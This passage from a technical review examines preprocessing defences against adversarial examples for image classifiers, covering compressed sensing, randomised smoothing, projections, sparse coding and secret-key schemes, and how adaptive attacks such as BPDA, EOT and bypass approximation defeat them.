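Unlike the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ theorems of Dhaliwal and Hambrook, this theorem allows for images that are only approximately sparse. Peck and Goossens conclude that the label cannot change if this bound is at most τ. They state that, for a linear classifier, exactly sparse images and α greater than 2, the defence multiplies the guaranteed radius by at least α/2.

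No matrix in their setting satisfies that condition. They assume ΦΦ* = I, so the rows of Φ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

1. Such a matrix never lengthens a vector, so ‖Φu‖₂ ≤ ‖u‖₂ for every u.
2. If α were 1 or more, every u would satisfy ‖Φu‖₂ ≤ α‖u‖₂. The robust width property would then require ‖u‖₂ < ρ‖u‖₁ for every non-zero u.
3. A vector with a single non-zero entry has equal ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, so ρ would have to exceed 1.
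4. The theorem requires ρ to be at most 1/(4√K), which is never more than 1/4.

So α is always below 1, and the error bound exceeds 2ε. Multiplying Φ by a large number would raise α but also enlarge the perturbation's measurements by the same factor.

The error bound is worse for the random Fourier matrices that the defence uses. Peck and Goossens prove that these matrices have the robust width property with high probability only for α below 1/3, which makes the bound larger than 6ε. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on a 224 × 224 colour image allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, so the certificate would apply only to a network that already withstands every perturbation of length 36. The same proof uses the restricted isometry property for vectors with at least 144K non-zero entries, which a matrix can have only if it has at least 144K rows. K must therefore be below 0.7% of the number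 of coefficients.

Peck and Goossens state that α must be above 2 for a gain and below 1/3 for their matrices, but they don't mention that these conditions conflict. They acknowledge that a classifier must already have some robustness to benefit. They leave open whether the required amount, 2ε/α, is the least possible, and expect that future work could improve the constants. By the halfway argument, no improvement could bring the guaranteed error for all sparse images below ε.

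Computing the certificate is also difficult, because the defender has to know τ. Peck and Goossens suggest using verification software or strong attacks, but only the software would work. An attack that finds an adversarial example gives an upper bound on τ, whereas a certificate needs a lower bound. Peck and Goossens report accuracy under attack instead of certified radii, and any robustness they found has to come from something other than the theorem.

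### Randomised smoothing

Other methods give a guarantee about the label itself. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Let p₁ be the probability of that label and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. Peck and Goossens quote the certificate that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019: no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

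r = (σ/2)·(z(p₁) − z(p₂))

can change the answer. Here z(p) is the number that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p.

The formula comes from a worst case. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, which harms the leading label most when the images with that label fill one side of a flat boundary and δ points straight across it. In that case z(p₁) falls by ‖δ‖/σ. Since z(p₂) can rise by at most ‖δ‖/σ, the two values cannot meet until ‖δ‖ reaches r.

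For example, if σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, then z(p₁) is 1.28, z(p₂) is −1.28 and r is 0.64. For a CIFAR-10 image, this radius covers every perturbation that changes each of the 3,072 values by at most 2.9/255.

This certificate does not assume that images are sparse, and it holds for any classifier. But it is useful only if the network can still label very noisy images, because otherwise p₁ is low. The defender also has to estimate the probabilities from samples, which takes time and leaves a small chance of error. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the certified radius at 99.9% confidence is only about 3.8σ.

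A variant called denoised smoothing cleans each noisy copy before classifying it. The certificate still applies because the cleaning step and the network together form a classifier. A compressed-sensing recovery step could do the cleaning. Peck and Goossens present their defence as a low-compute alternative to denoised smoothing, but they leave out the Gaussian noise that the smoothing certificate depends on.

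### Smoothing after a projection

Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, combine smoothing with a linear projection. They compute Uᵀx, where the columns of U are p orthonormal directions, add the Gaussian noise to these p numbers, turn the result back into an image and classify it. If smoothing certifies a radius r for the p numbers, the label stays the same for every perturbation with

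‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ r.

The proof is immediate because the rest of the system receives only Uᵀδ from the perturbation δ. The perturbation can be arbitrarily large in the directions that the projection discards.

The theorem holds for any orthonormal directions, including random ones, but Pfrommer and colleagues use the leading principal components of the training images. On CIFAR-10 they keep 450 of 3,072 dimensions and get 85.8% accuracy on clean images, compared with 87.8% for ordinary smoothing. A random projection to 450 dimensions would discard about 85% of a typical image's squared length.

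With projection, the certified region on CIFAR-10 has a median volume of 10⁻³¹⁷⁵ within the cube of valid images, compared with 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ for ordinary smoothing. In 3,072 dimensions, this ratio of 10¹²⁰² is equivalent to making the region about 2.5 times as wide in every direction. But the region has not grown in every direction. The certified radius in the projected space is similar to that of ordinary smoothing in the full space, so an attacker who stays within the kept directions does not need a larger perturbation than before.

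Undefended networks are vulnerable to changes in the discarded directions. Pfrommer and colleagues ran PGD on a network without projection, allowing changes only in the principal components with the least variance. The attack succeeded about as often as ordinary PGD with roughly four times the ℓ∞ budget of ordinary PGD, and people could still easily recognise the images. Their method provably stops this attack if it keeps fewer components than the attack leaves untouched.

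### Certified sparse coding

Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, obtain a certificate from sparsity itself. Instead of rebuilding an image and passing it to a deep network, they apply a linear classifier directly to the sparse coefficients. Their system learns a dictionary D, whose columns are small patterns called atoms, and encodes an image x as the vector z that minimises

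½‖x − Dz‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁.

These guarantees rest on two assumptions. The dictionary must have the restricted isometry property, so that different sparse combinations of atoms look different. The image must also have a positive encoder gap, which measures how far the unused atoms are from entering the code. An atom enters when its inner product with the unexplained part of the image, x − Dz, reaches λ in absolute value. For a chosen number s, the gap is the largest margin by which all but s of the atoms fall short of λ.

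The certificate is easiest to follow when the atoms are orthonormal, because the encoder is then soft thresholding. Let the threshold λ be 2 and let the image have coefficients (10, 3, 1, 0.2). The code is (8, 1, 0, 0), and the coefficients of the two unused atoms are 1 and 1.8 below the threshold. With classifier weights (1, −2, 5, 5), the score is 6. The table shows how large a perturbation can be without changing the sign of the score, depending on how many atoms we allow into the code when deriving the certificate.

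| Atoms allowed, s | Encoder gap | Length of their weights | Score divided by that length | Certified ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.24 | 2.68 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 5.48 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 4 | No limit | 7.42 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The certified radius is either the gap or the score divided by the length of the weights, whichever is smaller. Allowing fewer atoms makes the score harder to change but the gap easier to cross. Here, allowing three atoms gives the largest certified radius, 1.10. Ignoring sparsity would reduce it to 0.81.

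Sulam and colleagues prove a certificate of this type for dictionaries with more atoms than pixels. The atoms in these dictionaries overlap, and the radius also depends on how similar they are. Sulam and colleagues found positive encoder gaps for MNIST and CIFAR-10 with learned dictionaries, and a defender can measure the gap on each image. The exact restricted isometry constant is generally too hard to compute, but the correlations between atoms give an upper bound on it.

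They also prove that robustness on the training images carries over to new ones if the encoder gap on every training image is more than twice the perturbation budget. For d pixels, p atoms and m training images, the average loss on training images and on new images differs by at most the order of √((d + 1)p/m) times the largest possible loss. With MNIST's 784 pixels and 60,000 training images, that factor is below 1 only for dictionaries with at most 76 atoms, even ignoring the logarithmic terms. The certificate for an individual image does not depend on this result.

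## How do attackers get through the preprocessing step?

Few of the defences described so far come with a useful certificate, so their value depends on how hard it is to find a perturbation that survives the preprocessing. Attackers who take the preprocessing into account have usually found one with standard tools. They compute the gradient through the preprocessing exactly where they can and approximate it otherwise. If the preprocessing is random, they average the gradient over random draws.

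### A fixed projection

Suppose a classifier g receives z = Ax, where the matrix A is fixed and known. By the chain rule,

∇ₓL(g(Ax), y) = Aᵀ ∇_z L(g(z), y).

The attacker computes the loss gradient for the m projected numbers, as for any network, and multiplies it by the transpose of the projection matrix A to get the gradient for the pixels. If A is the single row (1, 2) and the loss rises by 3 for each unit increase in the projected number, the gradient for the two pixels is (3, 6). PGD then runs on the whole system without changes.

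This gradient always lies in the row space of A, so an ℓ2-bounded attacker who follows it puts none of the perturbation into directions that A erases. Against an ensemble such as RP-Ensemble, the attacker computes the gradient of the combined output by backpropagating through every network and its matrix.

### Unrolling the recovery loop

A recovery step is usually a loop, and the attacker can unroll it by writing out each iteration as a layer of a network. Automatic differentiation then computes gradients backwards through these layers.

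Attackers can bypass the defence of Bafna and colleagues by computing gradients through it, although its developers describe it as non-differentiable. Tramèr and colleagues rebuilt it from the developers' code in a form that supports automatic differentiation. They then ran the ℓ0 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack on the whole system, with up to 500 steps of gradient descent before each decision about which pixels to restore.

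Bafna and colleagues reported 77.7% accuracy on MNIST with 55 corrupted pixels. Tramèr and colleagues doubted this figure even before they attacked the defence, because earlier work had found that changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read a digit differently. Their attack changed a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 on an undefended network.

The assumption that failed was that selecting the largest entries would stop an attacker from using gradients.

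In a longer loop, such as that of Peck and Goossens, the gradient could vanish or explode. However, the measurements y enter their calculation again in every round, which limits both problems. Let J_i be the derivative of the estimate after i rounds with respect to y. Then

J_i = D_i(ΨΦ* + (I − ΨΦ*ΦΨ⁻¹)J_{i−1}),

where I is the identity matrix and D_i is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coefficient above the threshold and a 0 for the rest. The term ΨΦ* does not pass through any earlier round, so it does not shrink as the loop gets longer. If Ψ is orthonormal, the two terms in the bracket are at right angles, and the norm of J_i is at most √i, or 8 after 64 rounds. (Shearlets are not orthonormal, so the bound does not cover them.)

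An attacker can also avoid the loop by searching only among images that the preprocessing leaves unchanged, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner suggest in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only such images, and optimises z. For a sparse recovery step, z could be the k coefficients that the image uses and h the inverse transform. This would turn the earlier argument about perturbations that keep an image sparse into a practical attack.

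"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tests two attacks on Defense-GAN, which replaces an MNIST digit with the closest one that a generative network can produce. The first attack used adversarial examples found among the network's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The actual defence only approximates the closest digit, and its errors disrupted the attack. The second attack used BPDA and succeeded 45% of the time.

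### Approximating the gradient

Some preprocessing has no derivative that an attacker can use, because it rounds numbers or calls an external solver. BPDA then runs the real preprocessing P forwards and a differentiable substitute backwards, most simply the identity. Developers design P to return an image close to its input, so P(x) ≈ x and its derivative is roughly 1. Therefore

∇ₓL(f(P(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤL(f(u), y), evaluated at u = P(x).

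The attacker proceeds exactly as in an oblivious attack, except that they compute the gradient at the cleaned image instead of the received one. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors tend to cancel over many steps, so the attack needs more steps than usual. Athalye and colleagues found that the real preprocessing has to stay in the forward pass. Using the substitute in both the forward and backward passes made the attack many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

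PixelDefend replaces each image with a nearby one that a generative model rates as more probable. Its developers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. They had dismissed an attack on the whole system because unrolling the search for the more probable image would take a lot of computation and the gradient would vanish. BPDA, which doesn't require unrolling, reduced accuracy to 9%.

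If the identity does not fit, the attacker can choose another smooth function. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value x into a row of l zeros and ones, in which entry k is 1 if x exceeds k/l. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a straight slope,

min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1),

on the backward pass. This cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50% to 0% at the same budget. With adversarial training added, the developers' attack left 80% accuracy and BPDA left 30%, while adversarial training without the encoding scored 47%.

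### Averaging over random draws

When a defence draws new random numbers for every input, the gradient also changes every time. Expectation over transformation (EOT) targets the average loss over all draws θ:

∇ₓE_θ[L(f(P_θ(x)), y)] ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ ∇ₓL(f(P_{θⱼ}(x)), y),

where the sum runs over M independent draws, which the attacker makes afresh at each step. The attacker needs to know only how the defender draws θ, not which draw a given image will meet.

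A small example shows why one draw of the random projection is not enough. An image x has three pixel values, measured from mid-grey, so they can be negative. The undefended classifier adds them up, which means its weights are w = (1, 1, 1), and labels the image "cat" if the sum is positive. The defence draws A at random from the four rows of signs in the table and uses the score (Aw)(Ax), whose gradient is (Aw)Aᵀ. The image is (2, 2, 2), and the attacker may change each value by up to 3.

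| Draw of A | Gradient | Clean score | After an attack on the second draw | After an attack on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (3, 3, 3) | 18 | 9 | −9 |
| (1, 1, −1) | (1, 1, −1) | 2 | −7 | −1 |
| (1, −1, 1) | (1, −1, 1) | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| (−1, 1, 1) | (−1, 1, 1) | 2 | 5 | −1 |

An attacker who sees only the second draw lowers the first two values and raises the third, which gives (−1, −1, 5). This fools the system when the second draw comes up again, but the other three draws still give the right answer, two of them by a wider margin than before. An attacker who uses the average of the four gradients, (1, 1, 1), lowers all three values, which gives (−1, −1, −1) and fools the system on every draw.

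Real defences have too many possible draws to list, so the attacker samples them. In the example, the derivative for the first pixel is 3, 1, 1 or −1, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of √2. Averaging M independent draws reduces the standard deviation to √(2/M), so halving it takes four times as many draws. It is 0.5 for 8 draws and 0.22 for 40.

The number of draws an attacker needs varies between defences. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) proposes a defence that sends each input along a random path through the network. The paper attacks this defence by averaging 10 draws, because more brought no significant gain. Against the *DRIFT* defence, 20 draws did far more damage than 5.

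An attack can also average across steps. In the example, three of the four draws give the right direction for any one pixel, so an attack that uses a single new draw at each step still moves in the right direction overall if its steps are small. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated published attacks with one draw per step. Against the total-variation defence of Guo and colleagues, the original attack used 1,000 steps with 30 draws each and always succeeded. One draw per step, with steps a hundred times smaller, succeeded 99% of the time with a thirtieth of the computation. They conclude that most of these defences are not random enough to stop even ordinary PGD, and that EOT helps only against those with more randomness.

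### Three random defences under averaged attacks

The table compares accuracy under the developers' own attacks with accuracy under attacks that average over draws. Athalye and colleagues tested the first two defences and Tramèr and colleagues tested ME-Net.

| Defence | Images and budget | Developers' attack | Averaged attack | Draws per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total-variation minimisation | ImageNet, ℓ2 length about 1% of the image's | Over 60% for the best of five transformations | 0% | 30 |
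| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% | 30 |
| ME-Net | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 35% | 15% | 40 |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 50% | 32% | 40 |

Guo and colleagues' total-variation defence drops random pixels and fills them in with a solver. Their own white-box attacks on it failed, and they described the attacker's ignorance of the random draws as "particularly crucial". Athalye and colleagues treated the defence as the identity function in the backward pass and averaged the gradients over many draws. Their attack made the classifier give every test image the wrong label they had randomly chosen for it. The attacker did not need to know the draw, contrary to what Guo and colleagues had assumed, because a perturbation that works on most draws is enough.

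Guo and colleagues had also proposed image quilting, which rebuilds the picture from patches of clean photographs, but the same attack defeated it. In reply, they told Athalye and colleagues that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who does not know exactly how it works.

Xie and colleagues' defence enlarges a 299-pixel-wide image by a random amount and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. An attacker can estimate the average over all of them well enough by drawing 30 new combinations at each step. The developers' own attack used a small fixed set of combinations and overfitted to it. They had argued that covering many more would be computationally impossible and might not converge.

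Athalye and colleagues counted an attack on this defence as successful only if the system was wrong ten times out of ten. This largely answers an objection in *Stochastic Security* (2020), which proposes its own random defence and argues that evaluators should judge such a system by its average prediction, and that the usual 10 to 30 draws may be too few to establish that an attack has worked. The objection is reasonable for borderline images. In the three-pixel example, the attack on the second draw succeeds on that draw, but the average of the four scores is still positive. An image that the system gets wrong ten times out of ten is unlikely to be such a case.

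ME-Net drops random pixels and fills them in by assuming that the image has low rank. Its developers evaluated it more carefully, using BPDA, several random restarts, two attacks without gradients and two adaptive attacks of their own. However, they did not average the gradient within each step. Restarts do not correct the noise in the gradient, because each one repeats the same noisy search from a new starting point. Both adaptive attacks did less damage than plain BPDA, which suggests that they were poorly suited to the defence.

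Tramèr and colleagues then investigated why the attack failed on 15% of the images. The filling-in step hardly changed the masked image, so they used BPDA for that step alone and passed the exact gradient through the mask. This worked slightly less well. They then removed the preprocessing and attacked only the network, but could not push its accuracy below 10%. Most of the remaining robustness therefore seems to come from training on masked images, as ME-Net's developers had partly intended, and little from rebuilding the image at test time. The accuracy of a version of ME-Net with a different filling-in algorithm fell to 13%.

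ME-Net combined with adversarial training was less robust than adversarial training alone, which gives over 40% accuracy under attack with the same architecture. Tramèr and colleagues think the attack used in training was too weak. It used BPDA without averaging, so the network learned to resist perturbations well short of the worst ones. Before publishing, they contacted the developers of all thirteen defences they studied. One team did not reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked.

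### The Barrage of Random Transforms

By 2019, developers knew about BPDA and EOT and tried to build defences that would withstand both. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) describes BaRT, a system that draws on 25 kinds of image transformation and applies up to ten of them to each image, in random order and with random settings. One of these transformations deletes each Fourier coefficient with some probability, much like the random mask of Peck and Goossens.

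On ImageNet, BaRT kept 36% accuracy under attack, compared with 1.5% for an adversarially trained network. The attack averaged gradients over 40 random draws of BaRT's transformations. Raff and colleagues trained small neural networks to imitate the transformations and used these networks for the backward pass.

In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner rebuilt BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They attacked it with 40 steps of PGD and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, and every attack averaged over draws of the random transformations. The table shows how accuracy depended on the gradient they used.

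| Gradient used | Nearly all transformations | Differentiable ones only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Imitation networks, as in the original test | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact wherever possible | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The imitation networks made the attack weaker than ignoring the transformations on the backward pass did. One reason is that each output pixel of an imitation network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so the network cannot reproduce a crop, which may move parts of a 224-pixel-wide image much further. The networks were also trained on unaltered images, whereas BaRT feeds most transformations images that other transformations have already altered, and one bad approximation can spoil the gradient for the whole sequence.

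BaRT's developers helped with the details but could not release their code or trained weights, so the 25.2% comes from a reconstruction tested on a ten-class task, where guessing scores 10%. It is not comparable with the original 36%, which was measured on a thousand classes. The results within the table are comparable, and there better gradients halve the accuracy of the same system. Raff and colleagues had assumed that their imitation networks gave the attacker a useful gradient.

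Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defence of this type they could. They used only transformations with exact or smooth gradients and searched automatically for the most robust settings. For example, they replaced rounding with round(x) + (x − round(x))³ in both the forward and backward passes. At x = 2.3, this gives 2.027 instead of 2, with a slope of 0.27 instead of zero.

Standard EOT left this defence with 70.8% accuracy on Imagenette, but their improved attack left only 6.3%. The obstacle was noise in the gradient. After 200 steps of the standard attack, accuracy was 74.8% with 5 draws per step and 76.1% with 20, so extra draws alone did not help. They made several changes:

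- They averaged the network's raw class scores over the draws, then maximised the gap between the best wrong class and the right one. With this loss, going from 5 draws to 20 lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 62.5%.
- They used the same order of transformations for every draw within a step. With standard EOT, this alone reduced accuracy from 70.8% to 51.4%.
- They gave more weight to the part of the gradient that passes through the network's shortcut connections, because this part varies less between draws.
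- They used momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier steps and so averages out some of the noise.

The improved attack needs more than 1,000 steps before it levels off, which at ten draws per step means over 10,000 gradient computations per image. Its improvement over standard EOT was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where it lowered accuracy from 33.8% to 29.9% at a budget of 8/255.

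Combining the defence with adversarial training worked less well than adversarial training alone. The combination scored 8.7% on Imagenette and 41.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 37.1% and 45.3% for adversarial training alone. The training attack used 50 steps, too few to find strong perturbations despite so much randomness.

BaRT's developers also defended it by arguing that attacking it takes a lot of computation. In the NVIDIA blog post *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, they reported that their attacks took almost a year of computing time on one of the company's DGX machines. They compared this to cryptography, where a system is safe if breaking it takes too much computation. They did not expect BaRT to be perfect, and invited new attacks on it.

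*FenceBox* (2020) makes a similar argument for a defence that combines a random step with a non-differentiable one. Its developers averaged gradients over the random step only and tested each candidate against the complete defence until one worked. The attack reduced accuracy to 40% after 50 rounds, but they consider it too computationally demanding to be practical. An attacker could probably reduce the computation by using BPDA for the non-differentiable step, as Athalye and colleagues did against total-variation minimisation.

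Heavy computation may deter someone who has to produce many adversarial examples quickly. But the comparison with cryptography is weak, because each extra bit in a key can double a codebreaker's work, whereas the computation needed for averaging grows only in proportion to the number of draws and steps. Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

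### Attacks that do not need the gradient

If no substitute gives a useful gradient, the attacker can estimate one from the system's scores. For a small step h in a random direction u, the slope of the loss is approximately

[L(x + hu) − L(x − hu)]/(2h).

Averaging u times this slope over many directions u estimates the gradient. The method can detect a trend where the exact derivative is zero. For example, rounding has a derivative of zero at 2.3, but with h = 0.5, the points 2.8 and 1.8 round to 3 and 2, so the estimated slope is 1.

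Randomness causes more trouble for finite-difference attacks than for BPDA. Two scores may differ only because the defence made different random draws, and dividing by a small step h magnifies the difference. ME-Net's developers reported that their defence resisted one attack based on scores and another based only on labels. Tramèr and colleagues discount both results because such attacks do badly against any randomised system. The attacker can average the scores over many draws before comparing them, but this takes correspondingly more queries.

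Transfer attacks also avoid the defence's gradient, because they compute adversarial examples on a different network. The adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding had 80% accuracy under its developers' white-box attack. The developers also tested it on adversarial examples computed for an ordinary adversarially trained network, and its accuracy was only 67%, so their own results showed that the 80% figure overstated its robustness.

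### Results from 2025 and 2026

*DRIFT* (2025) repeats these tests on newer networks, with JPEG compression and BaRT among its ImageNet baselines. The table shows their accuracy under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, first with an oblivious attack and then with 40 steps of BPDA and EOT. DeiT-S and ViT-B/16 are vision transformers, a newer type of network than the other two.

| Network | JPEG, oblivious | JPEG, adaptive | BaRT, oblivious | BaRT, adaptive |
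|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 | 41.27% | 0% | 23.28% | 6.0% |
| Inception-v3 | 37.57% | 0% | 27.51% | 11.23% |
| DeiT-S | 19.05% | 0% | 28.57% | 5.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 35.45% | 0% | 31.22% | 7.31% |

JPEG compression uses rounding, which blocks the exact gradient, but its output is close enough to its input for BPDA to work. *DRIFT* attributes BaRT's failure to "gradient consensus", in which different random transformations produce similar gradients, so an attacker who averages them finds a direction that works against most of the transformations. The paper measures consensus by the squared cosine of the angle between two gradients.

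The paper's own defence uses four small trainable filters, with a training loss that pushes their gradients apart. Accuracy under PGD with EOT was between 48% and 57%, depending on the network. Adding BPDA weakened the attack, raising accuracy to between 54% and 64%, because the filters are differentiable and BPDA only replaced their exact gradient with a less accurate one.

The theorem behind *DRIFT* covers perturbations computed on a single filter, not on an average over several. In the three-pixel example, the squared cosine is only 1/9 for every pair of draws, but the averaged attack still works on all four draws. Low consensus therefore does not rule out a perturbation that works on every draw.

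Averaging can also miss adversarial examples, because gradients that point in opposite directions cancel. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* proves that PGD on the averaged system can overstate the robustness of a defence that picks one of several networks at random. Its ARC attack, designed for such defences, succeeds in cases where averaged PGD fails. *DRIFT* trains its filters to differ from one another, so its accuracy under EOT may also overstate its robustness.

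*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack against twelve preprocessing settings in a system with two networks. A small network answers if it is confident and otherwise sends the image to a larger one in the cloud. The attack lowers the small network's confidence, so that nearly every image goes to the cloud and overloads it. The settings were three levels each of JPEG compression, reduced colour depth and random noise, plus a median filter, random resizing and padding, and a combination of reduced colour depth with a median filter. The images came from CIFAR-100, the perturbation budget was 8/255, and PGD ran for 40 steps.

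Without an attack or preprocessing, 46.3% of the images went to the cloud. An oblivious attack sent 85.6% to the cloud when the defence used the most effective JPEG setting, and between 91% and 93% when it used resizing or the combined filter. The adaptive attacks used the identity for the non-differentiable steps and averaged over 8 draws for the random ones, and they sent at least 99.8% of the images to the cloud in all twelve settings.

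Lowering a network's confidence is easier than changing its answer, so these figures are not robust accuracies. Gu and colleagues also did not include a random projection or a compressed-sensing recovery step. Their experiment does add evidence that the two standard techniques work when the attacker wants something other than a wrong label. The strongest preprocessing settings reduced the small network's accuracy on clean images by up to 6.1 points.

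## Does it help to keep the projection secret or to keep changing it?

An attacker who knows a fixed projection matrix A can compute gradients through it, so some defenders hide A and others draw a new one for every input. Both make attacks harder, but neither removes the adversarial examples. Attackers can train a substitute for a hidden projection or learn about it from the system's outputs. Redrawing A leaves no fixed matrix to discover, but the classifier then has to work with every draw, and the better it does so, the less the randomness protects it.

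### Defences with a secret key

Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification*, treat the random transformation as a cryptographic key. Their system sends each image through up to 25 channels. Each channel has its own secret transformation and its own network, trained on images transformed in that way. The system then adds up the networks' outputs. The transformation can be a random projection, but in their first experiments it is a reordering of the pixels.

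The attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the general mechanism. They do not know the keys and cannot observe anything inside the system, so they have to compute adversarial examples on another network. The table gives error rates on 1,000 test images under the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack.

| Images | No defence, clean | 1 channel, clean | 1 channel, attacked | 25 channels, clean | 25 channels, attacked |
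|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 2.83% | 8.85% | 1.4% | 3.51% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.5% | 11.40% | 12.16% | 9.2% | 9.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 21% | 47.03% | 47.76% | 39% | 39.04% |

On CIFAR-10 the attack has almost no effect, but the defence nearly doubles the error on clean images because shuffling the pixels destroys the local patterns that image networks rely on. The attack is also easy to resist because its minimal perturbations often fail on a different network.

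Taran and colleagues recognise that an attacker might discover the keys or replace the secret steps with substitutes, so they assume that the attacker cannot access the system's internal results. If a secret projection matrix does leak, the attacker can do anything they could do with a public one, and the defender has to draw a new matrix and train a new network for it.

An attacker may also need much less information than the secret projection matrix A contains. Suppose the system uses A to project a 3,072-value image to 307 numbers and then returns a linear score. A has 943,104 entries, but the score is uᵀx, where x is the image and u is a vector of 3,072 weights. Raising the i-th pixel value by h changes the score by h·uᵢ. With 3,073 queries, one for the original image and one for each changed value, the attacker can find u and compute the best perturbation without learning A. Against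 a deep network, the same procedure estimates the gradient at one image.

### Training a substitute for the secret step

Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, tested secrecy against a stronger attacker, who knows everything except a 64-bit key, including the trained weights. Their defence, LINAC, uses a small neural network instead of a linear projection. For each image, it trains this network to output the colour at every pixel position, always starting from the same secret random weights. It stops training after ten passes over the pixels and gives the classifier the activations of a middle layer instead of the image.

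Guessing the key did not work. The classifier gets 93.08% of clean CIFAR-10 images right with the correct key, but its accuracy averaged about 30% over 100,000 random keys and never exceeded 57%. Attacks that did not need the key were much more effective. The table shows the accuracy that remained at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, counting an image as correct only if the classifier still got it right under all four attack methods.

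| Where the attacker computed the perturbations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| An undefended network | 81.91% |
| Ten LINAC networks with the attacker's own keys | 75.64% |
| Ten networks with a modified, easier LINAC, using BPDA | 51.17% |
| A network adversarially trained for ℓ2 perturbations | 39.20% |
| All 23 substitute networks together | 37.04% |
| A trained bypass of the secret step | 35.32% |

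An evaluation that used only the undefended network would have made the defence look more than twice as robust. Rusu and colleagues claim only that LINAC hinders attacks, not that it makes the network robust.

The last row uses parametric bypass approximation, an attack they devised for key-based defences. The attacker keeps the defended classifier's weights fixed and replaces the secret transformation with a new trainable function. The attacker trains this function on the ordinary training images until the classifier labels them correctly, then runs PGD on the combination. This requires no queries and no key. The combination classified 95.35% of clean test images correctly, and PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. The perturbations transferred only partly to the real system, whose boundaries between classes look more jagged than the combination's.

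Block Pixel Shuffle, an earlier key-based defence that reorders the pixels within blocks of the image, kept 69% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks from other networks but 0% under the bypass attack. Reordering pixels is multiplication by a secret matrix, so this result is directly relevant to secret projections. An attacker who knows the classifier's weights could train an ordinary m × n matrix in place of A.

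### Learning a hidden matrix from its answers

An attacker who has neither the key nor the weights can still send inputs and read the answers. Theorists have worked out how much an attacker can learn from such answers in a simpler problem, in which a system estimates the length of a vector. The system holds a secret m × n matrix A. The attacker sends a vector v, the system computes Av, called a linear sketch of v, and a responder estimates ‖v‖ from Av alone. The attacker sees only the estimate.

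If the attacker chooses every query in advance, the number that a random A can answer grows exponentially with m. An attacker who adapts to the answers needs far fewer queries, because finding any non-zero vector z in the null space of A is enough to defeat every responder. The attacker tosses a coin and sends either z or the zero vector. Both have a sketch of zero, so the responder cannot tell them apart. An estimate of zero is wrong for z and any other estimate is wrong for the zero vector, so no answering rule can be right more than half the time, however much computing power it uses.

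To find such a vector, the attacker has to learn the row space. *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (Hardt and Woodruff, 2013) shows how to learn nearly all of it from yes-or-no answers. In the paper's version, the responder only has to say "short" if the length is at most 1 and "long" if it is at least some larger number B.

1. Send many random vectors with independent Gaussian entries, and keep those that the responder calls long.
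2. Stack the kept vectors as the rows of a matrix and compute its top right singular vector, which is the direction along which they vary most. This direction lies almost entirely in the row space of A.
3. Send only vectors at right angles to the directions learned so far, which in effect takes a row away from A, and repeat.

The attack works because the responder estimates a vector's length only from the part in the row space, so it overestimates the length when that part is longer than usual. For example, with m = 307, n = 3,072 and Gaussian vector entries of variance 1, the squared length of the row-space part averages 307, with a standard deviation of about 25. If the responder outputs "long" whenever this squared length exceeds 307, the average among the vectors labelled "long", which the attack keeps, is about 327. Their variance is therefore about 1.06 in each row-space direction and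 still 1 in each null-space direction. With enough queries, the attack can use the singular vector to detect this 6% difference.

A responder could hide the difference at any one scale, for example by always answering "long" there. Hardt and Woodruff prove that a correct responder cannot hide it at every scale between short and long. If the responder ignored what it receives, the effects of each possible row-space length would cancel out when added up over all the scales. But a correct responder mostly answers "short" when the row-space part is short, which removes effects that would have pulled the average down, so a positive difference remains at some scale.

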